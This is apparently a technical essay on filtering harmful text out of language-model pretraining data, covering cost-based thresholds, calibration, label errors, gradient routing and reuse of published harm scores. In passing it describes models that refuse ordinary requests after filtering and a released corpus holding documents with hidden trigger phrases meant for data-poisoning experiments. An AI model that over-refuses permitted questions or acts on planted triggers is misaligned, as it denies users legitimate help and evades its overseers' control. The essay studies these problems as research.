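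Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, showed how to calculate the best threshold from the costs of the two errors. Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of a false positive and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a false negative. Acting on a document has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Acting is better when $p\,C_{FN} > (1-p)\,C_{FP}$, which is the same as

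$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 9, the threshold is $1/(1+9)$, or 0.1. A page with a 20% chance of being harmful then has an expected loss of 1.8 if the developer keeps it and 0.8 if the developer drops it, so the developer should drop it even though it is probably harmless.

To apply the rule, a developer needs to estimate only how many times worse it is to keep a harmful page than to remove a harmless one. They can do this by asking how many harmless pages they would give up to remove one harmful page. The question is hard, but every threshold implies an answer. A threshold of 0.5, for example, implies that they would give up at most one harmless page to remove one harmful page.

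Elkan warns that people often measure costs from inconsistent baselines. One public dataset on bank loans puts the cost of rejecting a good customer at 1 and a bad one at 0, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. A developer who rewrites documents could make a similar mistake. Suppose each rewrite carries a loss of 1 for compute, distorting a harmless page adds another 1, and leaving a harmful page in the corpus carries a loss of 9. A false positive then has a total loss of 2. Rewriting a harmful page also uses compute, with a loss of 1, so missing the page is only 8 worse than catching it. The correct threshold is therefore $2/(2+8)$, or 0.2, rather than $2/(2+9)$.

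Under this rule, if harm and benefit both grow in proportion to a page's weight, the best weight is either full or zero, because expected net harm changes linearly with weight and is lowest at one end. Partial weights are better only if harm or benefit isn't proportional to weight, for instance if the model can learn most of a page's facts at half weight.

### Restoring calibrated probabilities

The rule assumes that $p$ is calibrated, meaning that 10% of the documents with a $p$ of 0.1 are harmful. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with weather forecasts published in 1920. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts that gave a 40% to 49% chance of rain, so those forecasts were slightly too low.

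Training with heavier weights on unsafe examples, as Maini and colleagues did, breaks calibration, because a weight of $\lambda$ multiplies the odds of harm that the classifier learns by $\lambda$. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (2022) gives a correction, which for an output $a$ is equivalent to

$$p = \frac{a}{a+\lambda(1-a)}.$$

With Maini and colleagues' $\lambda$ of 100 and only two classes, safe and unsafe, an output of 0.1 would correspond to a true probability of about 0.1%. A developer who applied the 0.1 threshold directly to the raw output would be treating a miss as 900 times as bad as a false alarm. The correct cutoff on the raw output would be 0.92.

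Real classifiers don't follow this formula exactly. According to earlier work cited in *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers* (2026), weights lose their effect on models flexible enough to fit all the weighted examples. The toxic posts and comments that Maini and colleagues added to the training mix probably raised the outputs further. Elkan derived a correction for a changed base rate, but it assumes that harmful documents in the training mix resemble those in the corpus, and 4chan posts differ considerably from web pages.

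It is safer to measure the relationship. The developer labels a random sample of the corpus, without extra harmful documents or extra weights, and fits a curve from the scorer's outputs to the share of documents that are harmful. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve,

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w(s-m)}},$$

where $s$ is the raw score and the developer estimates $w$ and $m$ from the labels. Isotonic regression fits a series of rising steps instead, so it can follow other shapes. If the sample contains extra high-scoring documents, as in an audit, the developer has to weight each document so that the sample matches the corpus again.

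The evidence on how well recalibration works is mixed. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that a recalibration step roughly restored the calibration of tree-based classifiers trained on rebalanced data. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a popular rebalancing method, cites simulations in which recalibration couldn't always repair the damage. Elkan advised training on the original data and moving only the threshold. That is worth trying first, though a neural network may learn little about harm from very few harmful examples.

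The simplest way to calibrate a scale from 0 to 5 is to measure the share of documents at each level that people judge harmful. Of the documents scored 3 in Minder and colleagues' audit, 15% belonged at 3 or above, according to Claude's labels. Acting on level 3 is therefore worthwhile if a miss is more than 5.7 times (85/15) as bad as a false alarm.

### Three thresholds compared

In the earlier example, 2% of the 1,000,000 documents were harmful, and the scorer had a recall of 80% and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless documents. The table adds a higher and a lower threshold with invented but plausible error rates. The last two columns give the weighted total of errors, with each false alarm counting as 1.

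| Threshold | Recall | Harmless documents discarded | Harmful documents left | Harmful share of what remains | Cost if a miss costs 9 | Cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0 | 20,000 | 2.00% | 180,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Higher | 55% | 9,800 (1%) | 9,000 | 0.92% | 90,800 | 909,800 |
| Original | 80% | 49,000 (5%) | 4,000 | 0.43% | 85,000 | 449,000 |
| Lower | 95% | 196,000 (20%) | 1,000 | 0.13% | 205,000 | 296,000 |

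When a miss counts 9 times as much as a wrong removal, the original threshold is the best of the three, and the lower one is worse than not filtering at all. Moving from the higher threshold to the original one removes another 44,200 documents, of which 5,000 (11%) are harmful, just above the 10% that the rule requires. Moving to the lower threshold removes another 150,000, of which only 2% are harmful, no better than picking documents at random. When a miss counts 100 times as much, the rule requires only about 1%, so the lower threshold is the best of the three.

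A developer can also skip calibration and pick the threshold with the lowest total misclassification cost on a labelled sample, a method described in *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020). But the developer has to repeat this search whenever the costs change. Silva Filho and colleagues point out that calibrated probabilities, by contrast, work for any costs.

Some developers set the threshold by the share of text it removes, as in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* objects that choosing this share requires knowing how much of the data is harmful. An audit can estimate this, but removing exactly 2% of the documents in the example would still miss about half of the harmful ones.

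If the consequences of filtering errors are too uncertain to quantify, the developer can train models at several thresholds and compare them. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) tried cutoffs from 2 to 5 in steps of 0.5 for a medical quality filter, and 2.5 gave the best results on downstream tasks. For a harm filter, task performance mainly reflects the damage done by false positives, so the developer would also have to test how harmful the models are.

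### Two published choices

Maini and colleagues took the higher of two scores for each document to avoid missing harmful ones, then applied two cutoffs. They sent documents that reached a score of 1 to a rewriting model, so a false alarm led only to an unnecessary rewrite. They turned documents that reached 4 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request.

A false alarm is more serious at the second cutoff. If the combined score for the page about robotic sunglasses had been a 4, the score that LLaMA 3.1-8B gave it, the rewriting model would have had to invent a harmful request from a student's electronics project, and the resulting dialogue could teach a model to refuse ordinary questions about electronics. Using the higher score for the first cutoff and the lower score for the second would avoid many such cases, because a document would become a refusal only if both scorers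 gave it at least a 4. Taking the higher of two calibrated probabilities gives a result that is too high on average, so a developer who combines them this way should recalibrate it.

Minder and colleagues' threshold of 3 produced many false positives, but these probably did little harm to their model, since each one only added a comment to a harmless document. But if half of the 13,012 GPU-hours went on flagged documents, and 62% to 90% of those were harmless, the mistaken comments used roughly 4,000 to 5,900 GPU-hours. Not all of this was wasted, since the team could have counted some of these documents towards the harmless sample they were annotating anyway.

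A comparison model used the same threshold and learned nothing from documents scored 3 or above. It lost a document to every false positive, so a higher threshold might have served it better. The comparison therefore doesn't show how comments would perform against a well-tuned filter.

### Separate thresholds for separate domains

A calibrated score can still be wrong for particular kinds of text, because calibration controls averages, not individual probabilities (*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, 2025). Suppose half of the pages with a $p$ of 0.10 are medical leaflets, of which 2% are harmful, and half are forum threads, of which 18% are harmful. A single threshold on $p$ would keep or remove all of these pages together. If the developer calibrates each domain separately, the leaflets score 0.02 and the threads 0.18, so a threshold between those values removes only the threads.

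The costs can differ between domains too. In Elkan's example, a credit card company that approves a fraudulent payment loses the amount of the payment, so the best threshold depends on that amount. In a corpus, losing a page in Maltese might cost three times as much as losing one in English. If a miss still costs 9, the threshold for Maltese rises from 0.1 to $3/(3+9)$, or 0.25.

Every extra domain needs its own labels. At 500 labels per domain, a developer covering 20 domains would need 10,000 labeled documents, so it makes sense to start with domains where text is scarce or false positives are common.

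### Sending the grey zone to a second scorer

When a document's score is too uncertain, a developer can pass the document to a slower, more accurate scorer. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) argues for abstaining on such predictions.

The costs determine how wide this grey zone should be. If the second scorer costs $s$ per document and is always right, it is worth using when both $p\,C_{FN}$ and $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ exceed $s$. With $C_{FN} = 9$, $C_{FP} = 1$ and $s = 0.2$, the zone runs from a $p$ of about 0.02 to 0.8. A second scorer that makes mistakes justifies a narrower zone.

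In the table, 194,200 documents lie between the lower and higher thresholds, 8,000 of them harmful. Suppose a second scorer catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. Across the whole corpus, filtering would then miss 1,800 harmful documents and remove about 13,500 harmless ones. If each miss counts 9 times as much as each harmless document removed, the total weighted error falls from 85,000 to about 29,700. Scoring the documents between the thresholds with the 4-billion-parameter *propella-1* model would take about two GPU-hours. The gain would be smaller if both scorers tended to misjudge the same documents.

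The zone should extend below the original threshold as well as above it, so that the second scorer can catch some of the documents the first one missed. In the *Deep Ignorance* cascade, this would have meant also sending the second scorer some of the documents with only one blocklisted term.

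## What labelling errors do to the trained model

Suppose a developer trains one model on a whole corpus and another on the same corpus without the documents a scorer flagged as harmful, and the two models comply with harmful requests about equally often. Removing harmful text may have little effect, or it may have a large effect that didn't appear because the scorer missed half of the harmful documents. Comparing the two models can't distinguish between these explanations, and most studies of filtering make only this comparison.

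The test can also hide the effect of filtering. *Deep Ignorance* reports that always picking the longest answer gives 46% accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. The researchers' models were trained only until they reached about 50% on this test, so a model trained on filtered data could have scored almost as high by using this shortcut, even if it had learned nothing about the subject. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone.

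To tell whether a weak result comes from bad labels or an ineffective intervention, a developer can repeat the intervention with known amounts of error added to the labels. The developer flips a random 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the best available labels and trains a model on each version. If the effect shrinks steeply as errors are added, the errors already in the labels are probably hiding part of it. Extending the trend back to zero errors gives a rough estimate of how much is hidden.

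This works only if the best labels produce some effect. If they are close to random, the curve is flat at zero whether or not removing harmful text would help. The developer would then have to add documents whose labels are certain, such as synthetic ones.

### Random errors in a medical filter

The closest evidence comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, in which Rathi and Radford tried to train models that know little medicine but still know biology and everything else. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because the models they could train were too small to have dangerous abilities. They labelled individual tokens of FineWeb-Edu. One version of the filter kept the medical tokens in the model's input but excluded them from the training loss. The other also excluded them from the loss, and replaced them with a placeholder in the input.

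They measured the effect as a slowdown in learning medicine,

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C_b},$$

where $C_f$ is the compute used to train the filtered model and $C_b$ is the compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. With their best classifier and 1.8 billion parameters, replacing the tokens gave a slowdown of over 7,000.

For the noise experiment they flipped that classifier's labels at random with a set probability and trained a series of models at each noise level, the largest with 521 million parameters. The classifier was already wrong on about 11% of tokens, judged by reference labels. If its accuracy is $a$ and the flip probability is $r$, the new error rate is

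$$1 - a(1-r) - (1-a)r,$$

because a flip spoils a correct label but repairs a wrong one. With $a = 0.89$ and $r = 0.1$, the error rate rises from 11% to about 19%.

A small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective when the error rate was low, but changed little when it was already high. A developer with fairly good labels therefore has a lot to gain from improving them. Extrapolating the results to zero errors is risky, because effectiveness changed fastest at the lowest error rates measured.

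Randomly flipping labels returns some flagged tokens to training and removes some harmless ones. If the classifier flags 20 of every 100 tokens, the share that Rathi and Radford removed in another test, flipping 10% of the labels returns 2 flagged tokens and removes 8 harmless ones. The 2 returned tokens presumably explain most of the lost effect, since the slowdown depends on medical text, but the experiment doesn't vary the two errors separately.

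The random flips may also be more severe than a real classifier's mistakes. A real classifier is most likely to miss borderline tokens, such as the name of a mould in an article about cheese, whereas a random flip is just as likely to let through the name and dose of a drug.

High accuracy on the labels doesn't guarantee a good filter either. The document classifier in the same project had an F1 of 0.94 on document labels, and the token classifier had 0.89 on token labels, but filtering whole documents gave a slowdown of only about 30×. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, while about 77% contained at least one medical token, so many medical passages stayed in the corpus. Only half of the tokens in the flagged documents were medical, so a correct document label can still be wrong for about half of the text it covers.

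A low threshold can partly make up for a poor classifier. When Rathi and Radford filtered more aggressively, larger models came closer to the combination they wanted, predicting medical text badly and other text well, but performance on everything got worse. A better classifier avoids some of this loss. When every classifier removed exactly 20% of tokens, the more accurate ones generally made better filters.

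A scorer can also inherit errors from its training labels. In another test, a weak classifier labelled some text, and a much larger one learned from those labels. The large token classifier was better than its teacher, but the large document classifier was consistently worse than its teacher. One reason might be that the document classifier learned from tens of thousands of documents rather than millions of tokens, so its teacher's mistakes had less chance to average out. The same problem could affect harm scoring, where most small classifiers learn document labels from a language model.

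### Confining knowledge to part of the model

The more documents the scorer misses, the less well filtering works. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed training on all the documents and steering what the model learns from the labelled ones into a chosen part of the network, which the developer then deletes. In one demonstration, they steered only the word "California" into a single dimension of the model's internal state. After training, the words most closely tied to that dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not steered there.

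"Gradient Routing" describes a training method that confines what a model learns from labelled documents to a chosen part of the network, which can then be removed. The paper also reports an effect called absorption, which suggests that what the model learns from similar unlabelled documents may end up in the same part. In one test, the method was used to try to remove what a 28-million-parameter model had learned from children's stories that mention trees or forests. When only some of these stories were labelled, the method worked better than filtering the labelled stories out of the training data.

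In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) varied the share of missed documents directly. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They left a set percentage of the Spanish stories unlabelled, as if a classifier had missed them. No English story was labelled as Spanish, so this experiment, unlike the medical one, isolates the effect of misses.

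When the filter missed even a few Spanish stories, the model started learning Spanish. With an improved version of the routing method, it learned less Spanish at every miss rate tested. Here, labelled Spanish stories update only a small set of parameters, the model trains on some English stories with that set switched off, and unlabelled stories can update all parameters. The unlabelled Spanish stories still mainly updated the small set, probably because the model was already using it to predict Spanish.

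The confined model predicted English less well than the filtered one did. Spanish is easy to confine because it has its own vocabulary, so Shilov and colleagues ran a harder test, removing biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with labels from a real classifier. At the same level of general ability, the confined model had less knowledge of biology than the filtered ones, but it needed about 6% more compute to reach that level.

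### What a rough biothreat filter left intact

The models in *Deep Ignorance* are much larger, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens. Their labels were inaccurate, though nobody corrupted them on purpose. Shilov and colleagues report that the project's classifier had a precision of 44% and a recall of 98%, and that it removed over 8% of the training data. The blocklist alone removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, so these figures probably describe the blocklist rather than the encoder that reviewed its flags. If the 44% precision also holds for the corpus, about 4.7% of all documents were removed by mistake.

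The tests detected no damage from these mistakes. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and common sense, but scored at chance on biothreat questions when they had to judge each answer separately. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training meant to teach them the missing knowledge. They could still answer biothreat questions when given a passage that contained the answer, so the filter had removed the facts but not the ability to use them.

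Broad benchmarks may be poorly suited to detecting false positives. If a filter removes every page on one narrow subject, a model's score on a test with a few questions on each of 53 subjects will hardly change. The researchers warn that removing so much text could change a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss.

The researchers also rewrote papers on biothreats to contain false information and added them to the last phase of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the test questions. If so, a document that the filter misses can raise a model's test score without teaching it anything true.

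### From knowledge to dispositions

All of these experiments remove knowledge of a subject or a language, so they are only indirect evidence about dispositions, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime. Researchers disagree about how far the results carry over. Rathi and Radford expect them to extend to filters against misaligned behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that dispositions work differently, partly on the basis of its tests of some of Maini and colleagues' filtered models, which were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones.

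Rathi and Radford's refusal experiments suggest one reason for a difference. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model whose pretraining data had placeholders in place of medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and hardly refused anything else. Rathi and Radford think this model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That wouldn't work for toxicity, because most of the words in an insult also appear in harmless text.

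An older paper, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, has a result that fits this explanation. It compared models pretrained on text filtered at different toxicity thresholds and found that stricter filtering made them less toxic but also worse at recognising toxic text. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* found that including some toxic text in pretraining makes toxicity easier to reduce later, which also fits.

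In an experiment that adds errors to the labels, a model's dispositions might not worsen steadily as the errors increase. A filter that misses some toxic text could leave the model with enough examples to recognise toxicity, and after post-training that model might behave better than one trained with a perfect filter. A developer who tested the models only after post-training could conclude that the labels don't matter, or even that bad labels are better. Measuring every model before and after post-training would help to avoid this mistake.

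A more direct test would be to corrupt the labels of a filter known to change a model's disposition. Tice and colleagues' keyword list is a good candidate, since filtering with it reduced misaligned choices even though it removed many irrelevant pages.

### Two harm filters

Maini and colleagues built up their training data in steps. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests.

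| Pretraining data | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|
| All documents, unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten documents with scores of 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues made from documents with scores of 4 and 5 | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education texts | 20.0% |
| Plus warning tokens in harmful text | 8.4% |

These rates were measured after safety training followed by fine-tuning on mathematics problems. After safety training alone, all the models compared had rates close to zero, so a developer who stopped there would have seen almost no difference between them.

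Training only on documents with a score of 0 barely changed the average on standard benchmarks (42.7% against 42.8%). But Maini and colleagues call models trained only on safe text "brittle", which they attribute to the lack of exposure to unsafe patterns.

False positives might explain why this model did worse than the unfiltered one, because the rubric and the scorers gave many harmless pages scores above 0. Filtering out those pages probably left much less text about law, politics and conflict, which may help a model recognise a harmful request. The stable benchmark average doesn't rule this out, because most of the benchmarks cover science, mathematics and common sense. Missed documents can't explain the worse result, because the unfiltered model trained on all of them and more.

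Putting the wrongly flagged harmless pages back and retraining would be one way to find out. If the compliance rate fell to 38.8% or below, false positives would be the problem. If it stayed near 43.8%, lack of exposure would be the better explanation. A second run of each model would also help, since some of the five-point gap could be chance.

In Minder and colleagues' study, the comparison model, Filtered, got no training signal from documents scored 3 or above. An unfiltered model, Vanilla, was trained on the same tokens in the same order. If the classifier's precision of about 10% to 38% also holds for tokens, only about 3 to 10 billion of the 27.6 billion tokens that gave Filtered no training signal came from harmful documents.

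First-person comments changed the models in ways that filtering alone did not. In moral dilemmas, Filtered and Vanilla both put learning and creativity first, while the models trained with comments from the start put truthfulness and justice first. Those models also chose fewer risky actions, and every model trained with comments resisted jailbreaks better than Filtered and Vanilla.

This filter mostly removed harmless text, and it missed an unknown number of harmful documents. All the models also had the same post-training, which could have hidden a difference between Filtered and Vanilla. The results therefore don't establish that removing harmful text does little for a model's values.

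### Scattered and concentrated errors

The noise experiments scatter errors at random, but real scorers repeat the same mistake on one topic, dialect or format. Suppose a scorer wrongly flags 50,000 of 1,000,000 harmless documents. The errors might be spread evenly or cover every document on one topic. To tag a flagged document, the developer inserts a warning token at 5% of its positions, as Maini and colleagues did.

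| | Errors spread evenly | Errors all on one topic |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering: share of that topic lost | 5% | 100% |
| Filtering: share of other topics lost | 5% | 0% |
| Tagging: chance of a warning token at any position, in that topic | 0.25% | 5% |
| Tagging: the same chance in other topics | 0.25% | 0% |

Filtering removes a little text from every topic if labelling errors are scattered, but it removes a whole topic if they are concentrated there. The difference may be even greater with tagging, where a search procedure avoids the continuations with the highest chance of a warning token. If scattered errors raise that chance by about 0.25% for every harmless continuation, the ranking barely changes. If the errors fall on one topic, the model learns to predict a warning token there as often as in harmful text, so the search avoids the topic.

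The model also learns a pattern from consistent misses. Suppose the scorer misses dangerous instructions whenever they are polite, like the forum reply about poisoning the neighbour's dog. After filtering, the harmful text left in the corpus would be mostly polite. After tagging, the model would learn that polite instructions carry no warning, and the search might favour them. Scattered misses only dilute the effect, although the medical experiment shows that even a little dilution can be harmful.

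Nobody seems to have published an experiment that compares scattered errors with the same number of concentrated errors. The nearest evidence comes from Welbl and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, who found that making models less toxic worsened their predictions of harmless African American English more than their predictions of white-aligned English.

### Following safety data sheets into the model

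Wrongly flagging safety data sheets is probably a concentrated error of this kind. The table shows which steps from the scorer's mistake to the model's behaviour have been measured and which are only inferred.

| Step | If the developer filters | If the developer tags |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer gives data sheets high harm scores | Measured, but not how many sheets are affected | The same |
| The training data change | Certain: the flagged sheets are gone | Certain: the flagged sheets contain warning tokens |
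| The model learns something different | Inferred: it predicts such text less well | Inferred: it expects a warning near first-aid instructions |
| The model behaves differently | Inferred: it gives wrong advice about chemicals | Inferred: the search steers it away from the right advice |

The medical experiment makes the last two steps plausible for filtering. Models trained with medical text filtered out rarely answered that they didn't know. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on filtered documents answered that a cold typically occurs when the temperature is below 40°F. Another filtered model listed bullying and social media among the causes of botulism. A model trained without any data sheets might just as fluently advise someone who has swallowed drain cleaner to vomit, which can burn the throat a second time.

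The damage would probably be smaller than in medicine, though. Rathi and Radford tried to remove that whole field, whereas much of what data sheets contain also appears on poison-control websites and in household guides, which a scorer might let through.

Filtering could also make a model refuse harmless requests. In the refusal experiments, the model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. If a developer filters out data sheets and later trains the model to refuse questions about chemical weapons, the model might also refuse the question about drain cleaner. This is a guess, because the model in the experiments had lost far more text than this one would.

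For tagging, the best evidence is that the warning token has lasting effects. When Maini and colleagues used it throughout pretraining, the model complied with about 8% of harmful requests after the mathematics fine-tuning, compared with about 30% when they introduced it only in instruction tuning. Associations learned from wrong tags probably survive later training too.

There is also some evidence against a large effect. Their models did not become less helpful on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, although the same paper's introduction mentions a modest increase in refusals. A general test like this could easily miss a problem confined to chemicals. It is also unclear whether their training data contained any wrongly tagged data sheets, because the audit that found this mistake covered a different corpus and only one of the project's scorers.

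A developer could measure most of the inferred steps with a small experiment. They would first collect 1,000 data sheets and count how many the scorer rates 3 or above. If most do, they would train four models that differ only in whether the sheets are kept, removed, tagged, or kept while the same number of random documents is removed. They would then ask each model first-aid questions whose answers appear on the sheets.

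The models must be large enough to answer such questions. Rathi and Radford found that below about 1.8 billion parameters, even their unfiltered models were too weak to show an effect on medical questions. With smaller models, the developer can instead measure how well each one predicts held-out data sheets. If removing data sheets from the training data barely changes this, there is little reason to pay for the larger models.

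## Reusing released scores and publishing new ones

A developer who wants to know how many safety data sheets a scorer rates 3 or above may not have to run the scorer, because Minder and colleagues have released their harm scores and several other groups publish labels for individual documents. Downloading these saves compute, but the developer still has to check that the scores were assigned to the same text as in their own copy of the corpus.

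### What open corpora include

The table below compares ten releases. Its entries for RedPajama-V2, Nemotron-CC and part of HPLT 3.0 rely on descriptions by Idahl and colleagues. The second row is *Dolma 3 Pool*, the collection from which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built the training data for Olmo 3. A dash means the licence needs checking on the dataset's own page.

| Release | Size | Attributes | Scorer | What a reuser gets | Licence |
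|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 4.4 billion documents | Toxicity, language, text quality | Rules and fastText | Filtered text | ODC-BY |
| Dolma 3 pool | Over 9 trillion tokens | Topic | Classifier | Text, topic labels, text hashes | ODC-BY |
| RedPajama-V2 | Over 100 trillion tokens | Quality signals | Mostly rules | Text and raw signals | – |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion tokens | Educational value | Small classifier | Text and raw scores, but only for pages at 3 or above | ODC-BY |
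| Nemotron-CC | 6.3 trillion tokens | Quality | Several classifiers combined | Text sorted into five tiers | – |
| Essential-Web | 23.6 billion documents | Subject, type, quality | Small language model | Text and labels | – |
| HPLT 3.0 | 30 trillion tokens | Clean text, text type, personal information | Rules and classifiers | Text and labels | – |
| *propella-1* annotations | 3.0 billion documents | 18 properties, including safety | Small language model | Labels without text | CC-BY-4.0 |
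| C4 sample scored by HarmFormer | Not stated in the paper | Five harms, each Safe, Topical or Toxic | Encoder | Labelled sample | Not stated in the paper |
| Data of Minder and colleagues | About 500 million documents | Harm from 0 to 5 | Encoder | Scores, comments, list of documents | – |

Only the last three releases grade documents for harm, and none scores them for values. Minder and colleagues come closest, because the comments they inserted cite the relevant articles of their constitution. A developer could use these citations to find pages that raise a question of physical safety, for example.

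The *propella-1* annotations are by far the largest set with a safety label, but they cover little ordinary English text. More than half are for FineWeb2 pages in six other European languages. The only general English web pages come from Nemotron-CC's high-quality split, so they probably contain less harmful text than the English web as a whole.

### Why raw scores are worth more than filtered text

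One row in *reflection sample 2k*, a sample of the data that Minder and colleagues released, is a page about a film series on women warriors. It apparently has a harm score of 3, and its comment mentions Joan of Arc's execution. If the developers had published only the filtered text, this page would be missing, and nobody could tell that the scorer had removed a film listing.

Raw scores let a reuser choose a different threshold. In the part of Dolma 3 that Minder and colleagues scored, a threshold of 2 flags 12.9% of documents, 3 flags 4.7%, and 4 flags 2.0%. Researchers could also compare the raw scores with those from a second scorer and read the documents on which the two scorers disagree most, which is a quick way to find mistakes in both.

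A single level per document doesn't show how close the document was to the next level. Publishing the classifier's probability for each of the six levels would show this. At two bytes per probability, the file for 500 million documents would be 6 gigabytes, compared with about 2 terabytes for the text.

The labelled examples used to train a scorer are worth publishing too. Locus Lab's *safety_data* seems to contain those for the Safety Pretraining classifier, since it has one file for each of the classifier's four sources. Someone could use them to retrain the encoder without the hundredfold weight on unsafe examples and see how many of its false positives disappear.

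### Checking a score before using it

The first check is whether the score belongs to the exact text the developer has. Ai2 warns that the Dolma 3 pool predates quality upsampling and mixing, and directs people who want the Olmo 3 training data to a different release. An identifier shows which page a score belongs to, but someone may have edited the text since. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and it changes if a single character does. The developer should therefore match on both:

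```
joined = corpus.merge(scores, on=["doc_id", "text_hash"], how="left")
print(joined["harm"].isna().mean())
```

The second line prints the share of documents without a matching score. These documents need rescoring, because treating a missing score as 0 would let them all through.

*Dolma3*, an index of Dolma 3 documents compiled for a data-attribution project, seems to mix counts from two versions of the text. Nine of its first 50 rows list fewer characters than words. One row, for a page from a Catholic website, lists 339 words and 13 characters. The word count probably describes the original page, and the character count the cleaned text. The token counts are the word counts multiplied by 1.35, so this row lists 458 tokens for a text of 13 characters.

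A mismatch like this can let harmful text through. Suppose fastText gave the whole forum thread about garden fences a score of 0.19 before cleaning. A cleaning step then deletes the discussion of fences as a duplicate because another site had copied it, and leaves only the reply on poisoning the neighbour's dog, which would score 0.998. A developer who attaches the old score to the cleaned text and filters at 0.5 keeps the reply. Harmless text can also be discarded, if cleaning removes abusive comments from under a recipe and the recipe keeps their score of 5.

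The second check is how much of the document the scorer processed. The gte-large classifier from Maini and colleagues takes at most 2,048 tokens at a time, so unless the publisher split long documents into chunks, a low score for a book does not cover its end.

Next, the developer needs the exact version of the scorer. "The Safety Pretraining score" could mean the released classifier or the ensemble that Maini and colleagues used for their own data. In *Dolma3*, the schema version column contains "old" in all 50 rows. The index also gives all 50 documents a probability of at least 0.998 of being high quality, although it labels 18 of them as spam or advertising. Perhaps the file contains only pages that had already passed a quality filter, or perhaps "high quality" has a narrower meaning here. One probability is 1.00001, a known quirk of fastText, so the scorer is probably a fastText classifier,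 but this doesn't identify which one.

The developer can cover all three checks by running the stated scorer on 1,000 random documents and comparing the results with the published scores. If all 1,000 match, probably fewer than about 0.3% of the remaining scores would differ. If many don't match, it makes sense to find the cause before doing anything else.

Matching scores can still be wrong, so the developer also needs people to label a sample of its own data, with documents from every score level. A published audit of the full corpus is a poor substitute if the developer uses only part of it. Medical pages alone, for example, will have a different prevalence of the scored attribute and different false positives.

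The last check is for duplicates. Zyphra, an AI company, found that quality scores within the same duplicate cluster of the DCLM corpus ranged from about 0.04 to about 0.2. A threshold of 0.1 would keep some copies and drop others. With a harm score, a slightly different copy of a page the developer meant to remove could stay in the corpus, so it is safer to give every copy the highest harm score in its cluster. Duplicates can also distort an audit. The largest cluster Zyphra found had about a million documents, all variations on a template about whether a website is safe. If a scorer misjudges that template, a per-document error rate would count the same mistake about a million times.

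Developers who combine corpora can't directly compare scores from different classifiers, because a 0.3 from one doesn't mean the same as a 0.3 from another. Placeholder Labs, which assembled a pool of 41 million academic documents, leaves the shared quality field empty and keeps each inherited score only as evidence about its own source.

The documentation is also worth reading for anything the publisher added. The training mix of Minder and colleagues still contains 60,000 documents, some with hidden trigger phrases, meant for data poisoning experiments that they never ran. About 10% of their comments mention a fact about the assistant's identity, such as its name or the lab that made it. They disclose both, but a developer who trained on the comments without noticing these facts could produce a model that names the wrong lab as its maker.

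### Data safety report cards

Maini and colleagues propose that every dataset release include a "data safety report card" with two parts. The first is a chart of how many documents in a sample fall at each level of their harm scale. The second gives the frequency, per million tokens, of phrases associated with 14 categories of harm, such as violent crimes, hate, privacy and elections. Each category has about 50 phrases, and a search index called Infini-gram counts them quickly even in a very large corpus.

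The phrase counts are easy to reproduce, and anyone can inspect the lists. But many of the phrases are names for harms, which are more common in news, legal writing and prevention material than in harmful text. The table applies the lists to five invented sentences.

| Sentence | Category | Count |
|---|---|---|
| "If thoughts of self harm return, call a suicide hotline, and don't give up." | Suicide and self-harm | 3 |
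| "This do it yourself kit includes a shelf and six screws." | Suicide and self-harm | 1 |
| "The jury convicted him of wire fraud, money laundering and tax evasion." | Non-violent crimes | 3 |
| "Nuclear fission releases energy by splitting atoms." | Indiscriminate weapons | 1 |
| "Families like yours should be chased out of this town." | None | 0 |

The four harmless sentences add eight to the counts, and the threat adds nothing. The hate list includes "racial slurs" and "hate propaganda", but people who write hate propaganda seldom use that term for it. The Duluth postcard page contains none of the listed phrases, even though "mob lynching" is one of them. Some phrases count towards two categories, such as "counterfeit goods", which counts towards both non-violent crimes and intellectual property.

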